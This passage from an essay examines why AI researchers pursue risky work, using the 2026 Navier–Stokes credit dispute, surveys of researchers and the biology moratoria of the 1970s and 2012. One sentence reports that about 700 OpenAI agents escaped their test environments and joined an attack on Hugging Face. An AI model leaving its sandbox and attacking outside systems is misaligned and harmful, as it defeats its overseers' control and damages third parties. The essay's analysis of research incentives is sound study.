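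Even this modest benefit disappears if researchers care most about credit inside the company. Colleagues can learn of a result the same day, and managers can reward it with a promotion or more computing power long before it is public. The nearest rival may then be another team in the same company. But colleagues who know the work well may be better than the public at noticing careless experiments, and a lab that rewards care could make prestige among colleagues a reason to slow down.

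Secrecy also makes it harder to know how close outside rivals are. Structural biologists, who can consult a public archive, greatly overestimated their chance of losing a race. AI researchers who have only rumours to go on could be even less accurate.

Limits on publication can also affect work on hazards. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they feared the findings could reveal trade secrets. An evaluator who finds a dangerous flaw but cannot announce it loses the credit it might have earned them. If labs restrict such work more than they restrict launches, researchers gain more from building new abilities than from finding new dangers.

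### The race over Navier–Stokes

Competition among AI companies to be first is easiest to see in mathematics, because proofs have dates and authors, and companies cannot sell them directly. The best-documented case concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids such as water and air. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow could "blow up", meaning that some quantity, such as its speed, becomes infinite. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for an answer.

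On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that blow-up can happen when a smooth outside force drives a fluid. About 10,000 AI agents running an unreleased model had found the proof in 88 hours. According to Quanta Magazine, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had announced related results twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, with Alpöge, the Anthropic researcher who had found the Jacobian counterexample.

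Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, describe how the two projects overlapped. Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked together for about a year on a personal collaboration, with help from Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. They were extending a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed with a rougher kind of force. By mid-August they had proved blow-up for two related systems of equations. They also had a result for a version of Navier–Stokes with weakened viscosity, but held it back because they had not finished checking it.

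Buckmaster says he had written privately to someone at OpenAI, who suggested that he share details so that they could "avoid competing" and offered him computing power. On Sunday 6 September he spoke twice with OpenAI staff, including Sébastien Bubeck, who leads its mathematics team, and learned that the company had a proof. Engadget's *What's going on with OpenAI and the Navier-Stokes controversy?* describes the two options he says they gave him. He could publish his partial result and OpenAI would publish its own proof the next day, or he could write a paper alone on the full result and credit OpenAI's model. The second option left out Alpöge. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that Bubeck wanted this because Alpöge worked for a competitor. Buckmaster says that when he threatened to go public, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?", which Live Science used as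 the title of its article.

He also asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on his Codex sessions, which contained all the project's drafts. He says he got no answer about training, though he heard that the model did not look up users' data.

OpenAI gives a different account. In an announcement quoted by Willison, it says it began the effort on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that it "later realized" was about Alpöge and Buckmaster. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the company said Buckmaster's prompts over the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system, even through training. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that Bubeck denied trying to strip Alpöge of credit for Alpöge's own work and apologised for the remark about a career. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed him within the hour.

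The two sides disagree about whether OpenAI behaved fairly, but OpenAI itself says that a rumour of someone else's progress prompted its effort. Curiosity could explain part of that, since people want to try a famous problem when they hear it might be within reach, but it cannot explain an argument about whose name should go on the paper.

The prize money was not the attraction either, as OpenAI said it would not claim it. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that the proof seemed eligible only through a controversial loophole. The computing was also expensive. Willison calculates that the agents produced 300 billion tokens (the pieces of text a model writes) across all the problems they tried, which would cost $15 million at the public price of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion of them, or roughly $6.5 million worth. OpenAI's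 own cost was probably much lower, and Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an outside guess of about $1 million.

Publicity is a more likely return on that money, though it is hard to separate from scientific credit. A famous proof advertises the model that found it to customers and investors. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes Anthropic as OpenAI's biggest competitor. Commercial rivalry could explain Bubeck's alleged wish to leave out Alpöge even if nobody at OpenAI cared about scientific credit.

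The race did not obviously lower the quality of the mathematics. OpenAI spent another 17 hours having a model translate the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and Buckmaster and Alpöge had verified their published proofs in the same way. Even a hurried team has reason to run a check that is quick and reliable. The haste did more harm to tasks that no computer checks, such as acknowledging earlier work and agreeing on authorship. Testing a new AI model for safety is more like those tasks than like checking a proof in Lean, because no program can certify that a model is harmless.

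Three days after the announcement, more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration calling AI companies' use of mathematical problems as a benchmark "detrimental to the science of mathematics, and to the mathematical community". OpenAI later set up an independent group of mathematicians to advise it on how to assess and announce results. Gusev and Bernal Neira share the worry about rushed announcements, but argue that aiming AI at famous problems is not in itself harmful, since anyone with access to the models can now do it.

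Buckmaster and Alpöge also kept working, and on 20 November they released a heavily AI-assisted proof of blow-up with no outside force, the version most people mean by the Navier–Stokes problem, as Terence Tao (2026) reports in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*. Structural biologists who had been scooped responded similarly, by adding something the winner had not published.

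### Two proofs on one day

Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of another famous conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, according to Scott Aaronson (2026) in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The conjecture, open since the late 1970s, concerns the determinant and the permanent, two numbers calculated from a square table of numbers. Their formulas are the same except that the determinant subtracts some of the terms that the permanent adds. The subtractions allow a shortcut, so the number of steps needed to calculate the determinant grows only moderately with the size of the table. The proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using additions and multiplications. Lance Fortnow (2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*, called this "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

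Two companies are unlikely to solve a problem that old on the same day by chance. OpenAI may already have had a proof, or most of one, and released it when Anthropic's appeared. It might have done this to get a share of the credit, since a proof released months later would look like a copy, or to keep investors from thinking it had fallen behind. The timing alone is not enough to tell these motives apart.

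Both episodes show rivalry for credit, along with some company publicity. Neither shows anyone accepting a hazard, since a theorem about fluids or permanents cannot injure anybody, but the method used to find a proof may be hazardous. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents got out of their test environments and joined the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Gusev and Bernal Neira. Less than two months later, within days of hearing a rumour, OpenAI put about 10,000 agents to work on mathematics. We can't tell from the dispute over credit what precautions the company took, and a mathematics problem gives agents less reason to attack anything than a hacking test does. But the dispute does show that the wish to be first can lead a company to start a very large run of an unreleased model at short notice.

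### When an AI system makes the discovery

Scientists have traditionally earned recognition by publishing, on the assumption that they made the discovery themselves. In August 2026 Anthropic reported a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, a then-unproved conjecture about prime numbers. Gusev and Bernal Neira write that the work began when an employee who had no training in mathematics told an unreleased Claude model to "take a real stab" at the problem. The employee left every mathematical choice to the model. Claude generated more than 600 initial ideas and coordinated about 60 other agents. Mathematicians then condensed the argument and checked it for gaps.

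It is hard to say who deserves credit for this. The employee chose the question, the mathematicians made the proof readable, and other Anthropic staff built the model, which had learned from the ideas of earlier mathematicians. Buckmaster raised the same problem in his own field when he credited much of his success to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa and wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal.

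Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of commercially available coding agents a scope, such as a topic in optimisation theory, and told them to make useful progress, but supplied no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had written more than the two researchers could review in months. They argue that scientific careers rest on the assumptions that a result takes a long time to produce and that its author has checked it, and that neither assumption still holds.

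STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has already changed its rules. The programme committee for 2027 explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers, and each paper needs a video of an author explaining it. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names. Authors and reviewers may use AI. The previous two conferences drew about 800 submissions each, while the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November 2026.

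Some theorists want similar changes in hiring. Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026) describes a faculty group's proposal that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, plus any earlier ones, and test how well the candidate understands them.

These rules reward understanding, which takes time, and reduce the value of a fourth or sixth paper, so they may weaken the incentive to rush out many results. They do less to discourage racing for a single famous result, and a public list of named submissions could even help authors prove they were first. The rules also have little influence on frontier labs, where a researcher can announce a discovery to millions without a conference.

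If the strongest model can solve problems that other models cannot, whoever has it first has an advantage. Hammersley points out that Alpöge had access to Anthropic's most advanced models and tools, which a mathematician in an ordinary university department would not. Researchers who want to be first to prove a theorem could then compete to train the model that makes the proof possible. Curiosity would also give them a reason to train stronger models sooner, because one new model might answer hundreds of open questions. OpenAI has said that the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof also solved more than 100 other problems. Training stronger models carries risks that proving a theorem does not.

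## Reasons AI researchers give for going ahead

Some AI researchers have tried to explain why they accept such risks. Geoffrey Hinton gave the best-known explanation in 2015 to Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who helped to describe the unilateralist's curse. Hinton was then working for Google on deep learning, the use of large neural networks that learn from data. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015) describes their conversation at a conference at the Royal Society in London. Hinton said he thought political systems would use AI to terrorize people, and Bostrom asked why he was doing the research. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

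### What Hinton meant by "too sweet"

Khatchadourian heard an echo of Oppenheimer's "technically sweet" in Hinton's answer to Bostrom, and Hinton probably intended it. *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead* (Metz, 2023) reports that Hinton used to paraphrase Oppenheimer whenever people asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous. His answer to Bostrom was therefore close to a stock reply. People may repeat a line because it is true or because it sounds good, so the answer is slightly weaker evidence than a spontaneous confession would be.

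Hinton also thought most of the danger was far away. He told Bostrom that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070", when he would be over 120. He already doubted that people could control machines more intelligent than themselves, but on that timetable others would have decades to work on the problem. He saw misuse as a nearer danger, because he believed agencies such as the NSA, an American intelligence service, were already trying to abuse similar technology. He knowingly accepted some risk for the sake of discovery, but nobody had asked whether he would accept the risk of humans losing control within a few years.

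Hinton's view of the timing changed when Google and OpenAI built much larger language systems. According to Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ wins Nobel Prize for work he fears threatens humanity*, he said in 2023 that he no longer thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. He left Google that spring to speak freely about the risks, and Metz notes that Hinton had stopped quoting Oppenheimer. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, reports that by June 2026 Hinton expected AI systems to be much smarter than people soon. Perhaps discovery was irresistible only while the danger seemed remote. But Hinton was 75 when he left Google and had already shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, so he had less to gain from further discoveries than a younger scientist would.

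He has since explained his career in other ways. He told Metz that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he had not. In an article by Chelsea Sun (2025), he recalled thinking that AI would be "mainly good" and said he had not been very aware of the risks. He seems to have meant his early work, so this need not contradict what he told Bostrom. But someone who read only Sun's article would conclude that he had underestimated the risks, not that he had seen them and gone ahead, as his remarks to Bostrom suggest.

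According to Metz, Geoffrey Hinton left Carnegie Mellon University for Canada in the 1980s because he was reluctant to take money from the Pentagon, which funded most American AI research at the time. He was willing to move to another country over how people might use his work, but he kept working on neural networks.

Hinton also told Fortune (2025) that researchers work on whatever problem has caught their interest, such as how to make a computer recognise objects in images, and do not begin by asking what will happen to humanity. If he is right, many researchers never weigh the possible harm against what they hope to learn, because their curiosity keeps their attention on the problem.

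### DeepMind before it had a product

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is the leading example of an AI executive who presents himself as a scientist. *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026) draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with him and interviews with his critics and rivals. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, Mallaby writes that Hassabis's goal "is scientific enlightenment, not money or power". Hassabis told Mallaby that the true reason to build AI was to draw closer to "what might be called God", the intelligence that may have designed the world.

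Some of Hassabis's decisions support this. When he was a teenager, a video-game company offered him a cheque worth more than a million dollars in today's money to stay, but he turned it down and went to Cambridge to study computer science. Mallaby tells the story in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, a public interview about the book. Hassabis and his co-founders started DeepMind in 2010, when, in Mallaby's words, the first AI product was "clearly more than a decade away". The investor Peter Thiel put in $2 million. When Thiel's partners later asked about the product, Hassabis would reply that this was the biggest invention in human history and ask whether they really wanted him to name a product.

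DeepMind's founders had no customers to lose in 2010, and they could not easily have said that somebody else was about to build general AI, because almost nobody else was trying. They also knew about the danger. Mallaby says that every early AI lab began with people saying they must not destroy humanity, and Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, once put the chance of extinction as high as 50%.

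Hassabis apparently gave up money to work for someone who shared his view of AI. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for about $650 million, although Facebook had offered more, according to *Book review*, a discussion of Mallaby's book on the forum LessWrong. Hassabis turned Facebook down because its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did not seem to think AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Google could also supply the computing power that his research needed.

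Curiosity does not explain everything Hassabis did. The reviewer notes that he wants to surpass Newton and Einstein at understanding reality, which combines curiosity with a wish to outrank other scientists. When OpenAI's ChatGPT became a sensation in late 2022, he told Mallaby, "this is war". By then he was defending Google's business as well as his own standing, so his anger could have come from commercial rivalry, the wish to be first, or both.

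The history of AlphaFold, however, suggests a motive beyond beating other teams. After two years, DeepMind's team had the best system in the world for predicting protein shapes, and the team's leader wanted to declare victory and move on. Hassabis insisted on continuing until the predictions were accurate enough to help design medicines, and he replaced the leader, who thought this was impossible. If Hassabis had only wanted to beat the other teams, he could have stopped. He may have wanted the full answer or the medicines, and the extra work also brought him a Nobel Prize.

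### Interviews off the record

Hassabis knew that Mallaby was writing a book about him, but researchers may speak more freely when nobody will publish their names. The writer Jasmine Sun described having many such conversations in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. She would ask a researcher from a frontier lab, sometimes a friend and sometimes a stranger, to spend an hour talking about their hopes and fears for AI. Most expected AI to displace huge numbers of workers within a few years. She says it was not uncommon for lab researchers to believe there was about a 10% chance of AI killing everybody. She then asked why they were building it.

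The most common reason researchers gave was that the benefits would be worth the disruption. They hoped for cures for all diseases, very cheap goods and freedom from unpleasant work. Many also thought that somebody else would build the technology if they didn't. An Anthropic employee who was worried about the technology might reason that if the company left the race, OpenAI, xAI and Google would carry on, whereas staying offered a chance to make AI safer. Some also wanted a financial stake in the future before AI made their labour worthless.

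A few prominent people told Sun they did not much mind whether humans stayed in charge, though she stresses that such views are not common in the labs. One said he was more interested in what AI systems would do with each other in 1,000 years than in what would happen to humans next year. This is the closest her account comes to describing curiosity. His fascination with AI seems to have gone along with a low concern for people, which corresponds to a small *s* (the weight a researcher gives to harm) in the earlier inequality.

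These researchers had less reason than Hassabis to make a good impression, and some admitted to wanting money, so they could presumably have admitted to curiosity as well. But Sun was summarising many conversations from memory and did not say how many there were. Curiosity may also be so ordinary among researchers that nobody thought it worth mentioning.

Her interviewer wondered whether some of these people were just posturing. Sun agreed that talk of a "permanent underclass", meaning people with no economic power once AI does most work, is partly an edgy joke, but she takes it seriously because it affects where people choose to work. A friend doing a PhD at Berkeley told her that about half her cohort had decided to graduate early to join AI labs. That is evidence for the financial motive, although a curious student might also join a lab to use models that aren't available anywhere else.

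Sun also describes a fashion in Silicon Valley for "vice signalling", in which start-ups boast of aims such as replacing all human labour. People elsewhere may play down their indifference to harm, but people in these circles may exaggerate it, so a listener cannot assume that everyone is more reckless than they admit.

### An essay on self-improving AI

In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Jeff Clune answers the question that Sun asked in private. Clune is a computer scientist who recently co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a company that works on self-improving AI. He says he has thought about the risks for over a decade and lost sleep over them.

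His reasons are much like those Sun heard. He thinks that superintelligence could cure all diseases and end poverty, and that these benefits outweigh the risks. He believes that humanity will inevitably build self-improving AI, so the best he can do is help make it safe. He also argues that the methods he studies can improve safety directly. He and his colleagues have used them to search existing models automatically for surprising abilities and for failures that developers can then fix.

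He does not give curiosity, credit or money as a reason. He comes closest to curiosity when he hopes that AI will let people explore the stars and create things nobody can yet conceive of, which he counts as a benefit to everyone. A founder writing in public has to reassure employees, investors and critics, and telling them he was curious what would happen would not do that. The essay is good evidence of which reasons he thinks can justify the work, but weaker evidence of which ones motivated him.

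Researchers can use the argument from inevitability to answer the objection that they are making a disaster more likely, but it gives them no reason to want to do the work. A person who thinks superintelligence is inevitable could choose other work. Clune gives a reason by adding that he can make the technology safer. Hinton's "normal excuse" includes no such reason, so a researcher could offer it whether motivated by curiosity, ambition or a good salary.

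The belief can also be wrong, or true only because many people hold it. Few researchers believed in neural networks when Hinton took them up in 1972, so someone else might have taken much longer to make them work. According to the review of Mallaby's book, OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar.

In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Those who agreed were more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, but also more likely to name existential risk or the control of AI as their main worry (5% against 1%). Greater worry therefore does not always go with a wish to slow down. The survey cannot show whether people want speed because they think AGI is inevitable, or find that belief convenient because they want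 speed.

### Seeing less danger or accepting more

Hinton, Clune and the researchers who spoke to Sun all saw serious dangers in AI. Most AI researchers, though, may go ahead simply because they do not think their work is very dangerous. Someone who sees little risk can make the same decision as someone who is willing to take a large one. Both researchers in the earlier numerical example could truthfully say that the gain seemed worth the risk. But the one who estimated the hazard correctly needed curiosity and credit as well as money to go ahead, while the one who underestimated it needed only the money.

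O'Donovan and colleagues provide the most evidence on what researchers worry about. They emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to a preprint archive between January 2020 and February 2024. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed 4,260 responses, which came from about 4.3% of the people contacted. Of these respondents, 3,718 answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

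Besides the 3.4% who named existential risk, 4.0% gave answers about alignment and control. An answer could belong to up to three categories, so the two groups may overlap and together make up at most 7.4%. Ananya Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, writes that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story" for this reason. She also says the proportion was similar in universities and industry. Malicious use was the most common category, at 10.6%.

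A person's main worry is also a poor measure of how large they think other dangers are. O'Donovan and colleagues cite another team's survey of 2,352 AI scientists, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI. Those 41% cannot all be continuing their work because they think AI is harmless.

Nearly a quarter of the answers O'Donovan and colleagues received concerned what users do with AI, such as malicious or careless use. The team sees these answers as some evidence that researchers split the moral responsibility, answering for the research themselves and leaving society to answer for how people use it. A researcher who thinks this way can believe AI is dangerous without thinking their own experiment is. But two-thirds of respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects.

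Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested whether researchers who worry less also know less about the arguments for worrying. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and about 10% responded. Of the 111 participants, 66% were academics, 16% were industry staff and 9% were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme that Field had also attended. The sample is small and not very representative of the frontier labs.

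Many participants did not know a basic idea in AI safety called instrumental convergence. This is the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding shutdown, because these help with almost any goal. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

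Of the respondents, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (77% in the detailed results), but 43% thought that people generally overstate such risks. If everyone answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both statements. It is easy to agree that researchers should be concerned, because agreeing doesn't commit anyone to a particular probability of catastrophe or to giving up an experiment.

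People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The worry may also have come first and led people to read more about safety. Field asked participants to read one of four passages, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article. Their opinions changed too little to show a clear effect. One short passage is a weak test, but the result gives little reason to expect that teaching researchers the arguments would quickly change their minds.

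Many ordinary researchers probably carry on because they think the risk is low. That is a poor explanation for people such as Hassabis and Clune, who have warned of the danger themselves, or for the lab staff who reportedly doubted in November 2026 that their companies could release their best models safely. A strong wish for a result can also lead a researcher to believe that the risk is small, and a survey that measures beliefs only once cannot detect this.

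### Why the answers are hard to interpret

A researcher who says they work on AI to cure disease may be right about their motive, may be hiding another one, or may have failed to notice another one.

People have a reason to hide curiosity if they think that, unlike curing leukaemia, it sounds like an irresponsible reason for putting strangers at risk. Hinton seems to have felt this, since he smiled awkwardly and contrasted "the truth" with "the usual arguments" in his reply. The wish for credit may be even harder to admit. Being first is not among the reasons that Sun and Clune list, yet OpenAI and a pair of mathematicians had a bitter public dispute over credit for the Navier–Stokes problem. Either the people who care about credit are not the ones who gave the listed reasons, or those reasons are incomplete.

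Researchers may also fail to notice their own curiosity. Players in Kim and colleagues' card game underestimated theirs. But they were predicting what they would do, whereas a researcher explaining a career is looking back, perhaps over decades. This adds errors of memory, and Hinton's changing accounts may be an example.

But the stated reasons could also be the real ones. Someone who expected AI to cure most diseases and thought the chance of disaster was small would have a strong reason to build it, even without curiosity. The lab employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* acted as if they sincerely believed that stopping on their own would achieve nothing.

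It would also be unfair to treat every answer as proof of curiosity, reading Hinton's remark as a confession and Clune's silence as concealment. If a researcher's mention of curiosity is evidence that it matters, then leaving it out must be at least slight evidence that it doesn't.

### Choices that could separate the motives

Choices are better evidence than explanations, because people can reveal a motive by what they do without knowing that they have it. The most useful choices are those in which one attraction disappears and the others stay the same. The motives then predict different behaviour:

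| Reason for running an experiment | A rival has published the full answer | Nobody will learn who did the work | All rivals have verifiably stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | Little reason left | No change | Still wants to run it, with no need to hurry |
| Credit | Much less reason | Much less reason | Still wants to run it, with less need to hurry |
| Money | Depends on whether the result still sells | Little change if pay is the same | Still wants to run it |
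| Benefits to others | Less reason if others can use the result | No change | Still wants to run it |
| Someone will do it anyway | No change | No change | The excuse disappears |

Researchers' motives are harder to separate in practice, because a rival rarely publishes everything and a job at a lab combines money, credit and interesting problems. Labs could still learn something about these motives from their own records. Researchers who lose interest in a project once a rival has published the answer, even though patients or customers still need the work, were probably not working mainly to benefit others. If researchers work just as hard on projects that will never carry their names, credit probably matters less to them than outsiders suspect.

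A survey could test the same predictions under more controlled conditions, much as Hill and Stein did with imaginary rivals. It could ask AI researchers whether they would approve a training run with a 1-in-1,000 chance of serious harm to the public. Some would be told that the run would answer an open question, and others that another lab had already answered it. The survey could also vary whether the researchers would be named and whether a rival was about to start the same run. Everyone would see the same stated risk, so if the groups answered differently, the most likely cause would be a difference in their willingness to take the risk rather than in how large they thought it was.

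Such a survey would need far more people than Field's. If 30% approved the run when the question was open and 20% when it was not, detecting the difference reliably would take about 300 people in each group. O'Donovan and colleagues had more than enough respondents for this, but few from frontier labs. Approving an imaginary experiment also has no consequences for respondents. Researchers reveal more about their motives when they have to decide whether to give up a real experiment that they want to run and that somebody else might run first.

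## How biologists have paused risky experiments, and where restraint failed

Biologists paused some genetic experiments in the 1970s and some bird flu research in 2012, and many now oppose building bacteria from mirror-image molecules. Restraint failed in 2018, when the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. Most of the scientists in these cases worked in universities or public institutes, where competition for customers is weak, so their decisions can help show how curiosity and the wish to be first affect the risks researchers take.

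### The experiment that Paul Berg postponed

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was curious whether a virus could carry a foreign gene into animal cells, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Part of his plan was to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. When one of his students described the plan at a workshop, the microbiologist Robert Pollack phoned Berg to object. Pollack, who later called the situation "pre-Hiroshima", feared that a virus used in laboratories might turn out to cause cancer in people.

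Berg asked other scientists for their opinions and that autumn postponed the step involving bacteria, though no rule required him to. By the middle of 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had put a different combination of genes into the same bacterium, so Berg may have given up the chance to be first. The delay did him little lasting harm, since he won a Nobel Prize in 1980.

Other researchers were less patient. In August 1971 James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, complained to Andrew Lewis, a young virologist at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), that Lewis had not shared some unusual viruses with Watson's laboratory, and listed ways to force him to do so. Lewis thought the viruses might be dangerous and wanted anyone who received them to promise to take precautions. He sent Watson's laboratory some samples the next month, and the NIH later adopted his idea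 of a written agreement. Fredrickson notes that a number of researchers did not keep to it.

At a 1973 meeting on cancer viruses, a Yale scientist suggested that five or ten deaths might be a small sacrifice for controlling cancer. Watson replied that the people who died might have no connection with the experiments, and "most certainly not with the recognition and fame" of finding a cause of the disease.

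### Seven months without certain experiments

At a conference in June 1973, Boyer described how scientists could now join DNA from different organisms to make what biologists call recombinant DNA. Someone in the audience called out that they could now combine any DNA. Two participants asked for a discussion of the hazards, and the next morning those still present voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study them. The Academy chose Berg to lead the study.

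In July 1974 Berg's committee published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that could give bacteria toxins or antibiotic resistance they didn't already have, and experiments that would combine genes from animal viruses with other DNA that could copy itself. Boyer and Stanley Cohen, whose work had made many such experiments possible, signed the letter, as did Watson. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, stopped experiments he had already begun and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter limits.

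The moratorium had no legal force and was meant to last until an international meeting that the committee had promised for early 1975. About 150 scientists from 13 countries met that February at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Watson now wanted to lift the moratorium, and Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, demanded to know what had changed in six months.

The scientists found a safer way to resume their experiments. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, promoted working with weakened bacteria and viruses that could not survive outside a laboratory. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) wrote in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that these could make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude". Conference participants agreed to share them freely with all interested researchers, so that no team would fall behind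 for lack of them. They also agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment, and to keep deferring the riskiest ones, such as those using DNA from highly dangerous germs.

Only four or five people voted against the statement. The next day an NIH committee adopted it as interim rules for federally supported laboratories, and formal guidelines followed in 1976. Fredrickson writes that officials did not substantially relax the restrictions until the end of 1978. Most scientists therefore went without certain experiments for seven months, and then their work was slower and more expensive for several years.

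Berg and Singer write in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995) that scientists universally observed the moratorium. Berg and Singer had helped to organise it, and nobody was inspecting laboratories, so it is safer to say only that no breach is known. They add that over the next twenty years scientists ran millions of recombinant DNA experiments without documented harm to public health. The delay may have prevented no harm, but scientists could not have known this in 1974.

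### Why the questions were so narrow

The Asilomar organisers limited the discussion to laboratory safety. Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) is by one of the few participants who were not scientists. He says that many of the leaders agreed at a reunion 25 years later that the conference had succeeded only because the organisers had deliberately narrowed the questions.

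Critics see this as a way to avoid outside control. During the conference, the campaign group Science for the People sent an open letter saying that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own, and asking for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The participants never formally discussed the letter. Biosafety Now's *Spineless again* quotes the historian Susan Wright, who argues that NIH had already decided on voluntary controls and that the organisers had to exclude military, industrial and medical uses to protect that decision.

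Berg and Singer reply that they left out ethical and legal questions on purpose, partly for lack of time and partly because the applications were speculative and far off. They considered it more urgent to find out whether the experiments could make people ill. This is a reasonable defence for leaving out the alteration of human genes, which nobody could do at the time, but a weaker one for leaving out biological weapons. According to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists came together to set biosafety standards at Asilomar* (2025), the organisers knew that many participants were worried about weapons but ruled the subject out, citing a treaty that already banned biological weapons. The Soviet Union had signed the treaty and sent respected scientists to Asilomar while planning secret weapons work with the same techniques.

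The scientists wanted to stay in charge. On the last evening, lawyers told them about lawsuits and government regulators, and Fredrickson writes that this made them more determined to reach their own agreement. Their fear of government control was realistic. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on the research over the next few years, according to Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) recounts that New York's legislature passed a restrictive bill in 1977, which the governor vetoed only after furious lobbying by biologists. One of the lobbyists, Norton Zinder, had signed the letter asking for the moratorium. He could consistently support a pause and oppose a law if he wanted scientists to decide. A wish for independence may therefore have helped to restrain the wish to be first, because a scientist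 who broke the moratorium would have made a law more likely.

### The race for the insulin gene

In 1977, when several teams were trying to copy the insulin gene in bacteria, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the guidelines. It used a carrier for the gene that an NIH committee had provisionally approved but the NIH director had not yet certified. Cook-Deegan writes that the team learned of the mistake on 1 March and destroyed the bacteria on 19 March, after its head discussed the matter with an NIH official. The team then repeated the work with a different carrier, which NIH certified on 18 April, and announced its success at a press conference on 23 May without mentioning the breach.

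The episode became public that autumn. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reports that scientists were asking how the Californians had finished so fast under the strict rules when a Harvard group was taking considerably longer on similar experiments. Rivals who obey a rule have good reason to notice when someone else breaks it.

Cook-Deegan calls the breach inadvertent and says the team switched to a carrier that was less safe than the one it had given up, so the mistake probably added no hazard. It is also hard to tell whether the team hurried for credit or for money. Genentech, a small company Boyer had helped found, was in the same race and later patented the production of human insulin. But the silence at the press conference suggests that researchers who break a safety rule do not readily report it, even when they have done little harm.

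### Bird flu and the value of an answer

Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka had already made their transmissible H5N1 viruses when they announced a pause in January 2012. According to CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*, they promoted the pause with Paul Keim, the chair of the US government's biosecurity advisory board. Flu researchers around the world agreed to stop such work for 60 days.

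The two teams gave up less than Berg had. They already had their answers, and because they had submitted their papers, nobody could beat them to the original result during the pause. They lost time on the next experiments, but so did the other researchers who had signed.

The pause was meant to let scientists explain the benefits and safety of the work and to give governments time to review their policies, as Science News' *H5N1 influenza research moratorium ends* (2013) reports. This took a year. In January 2013, 40 scientists who had joined the pause declared it over, but only for countries that had settled the biosafety questions, according to CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013). The United States had not yet settled them, so researchers with American funding had to wait longer than some of their rivals.

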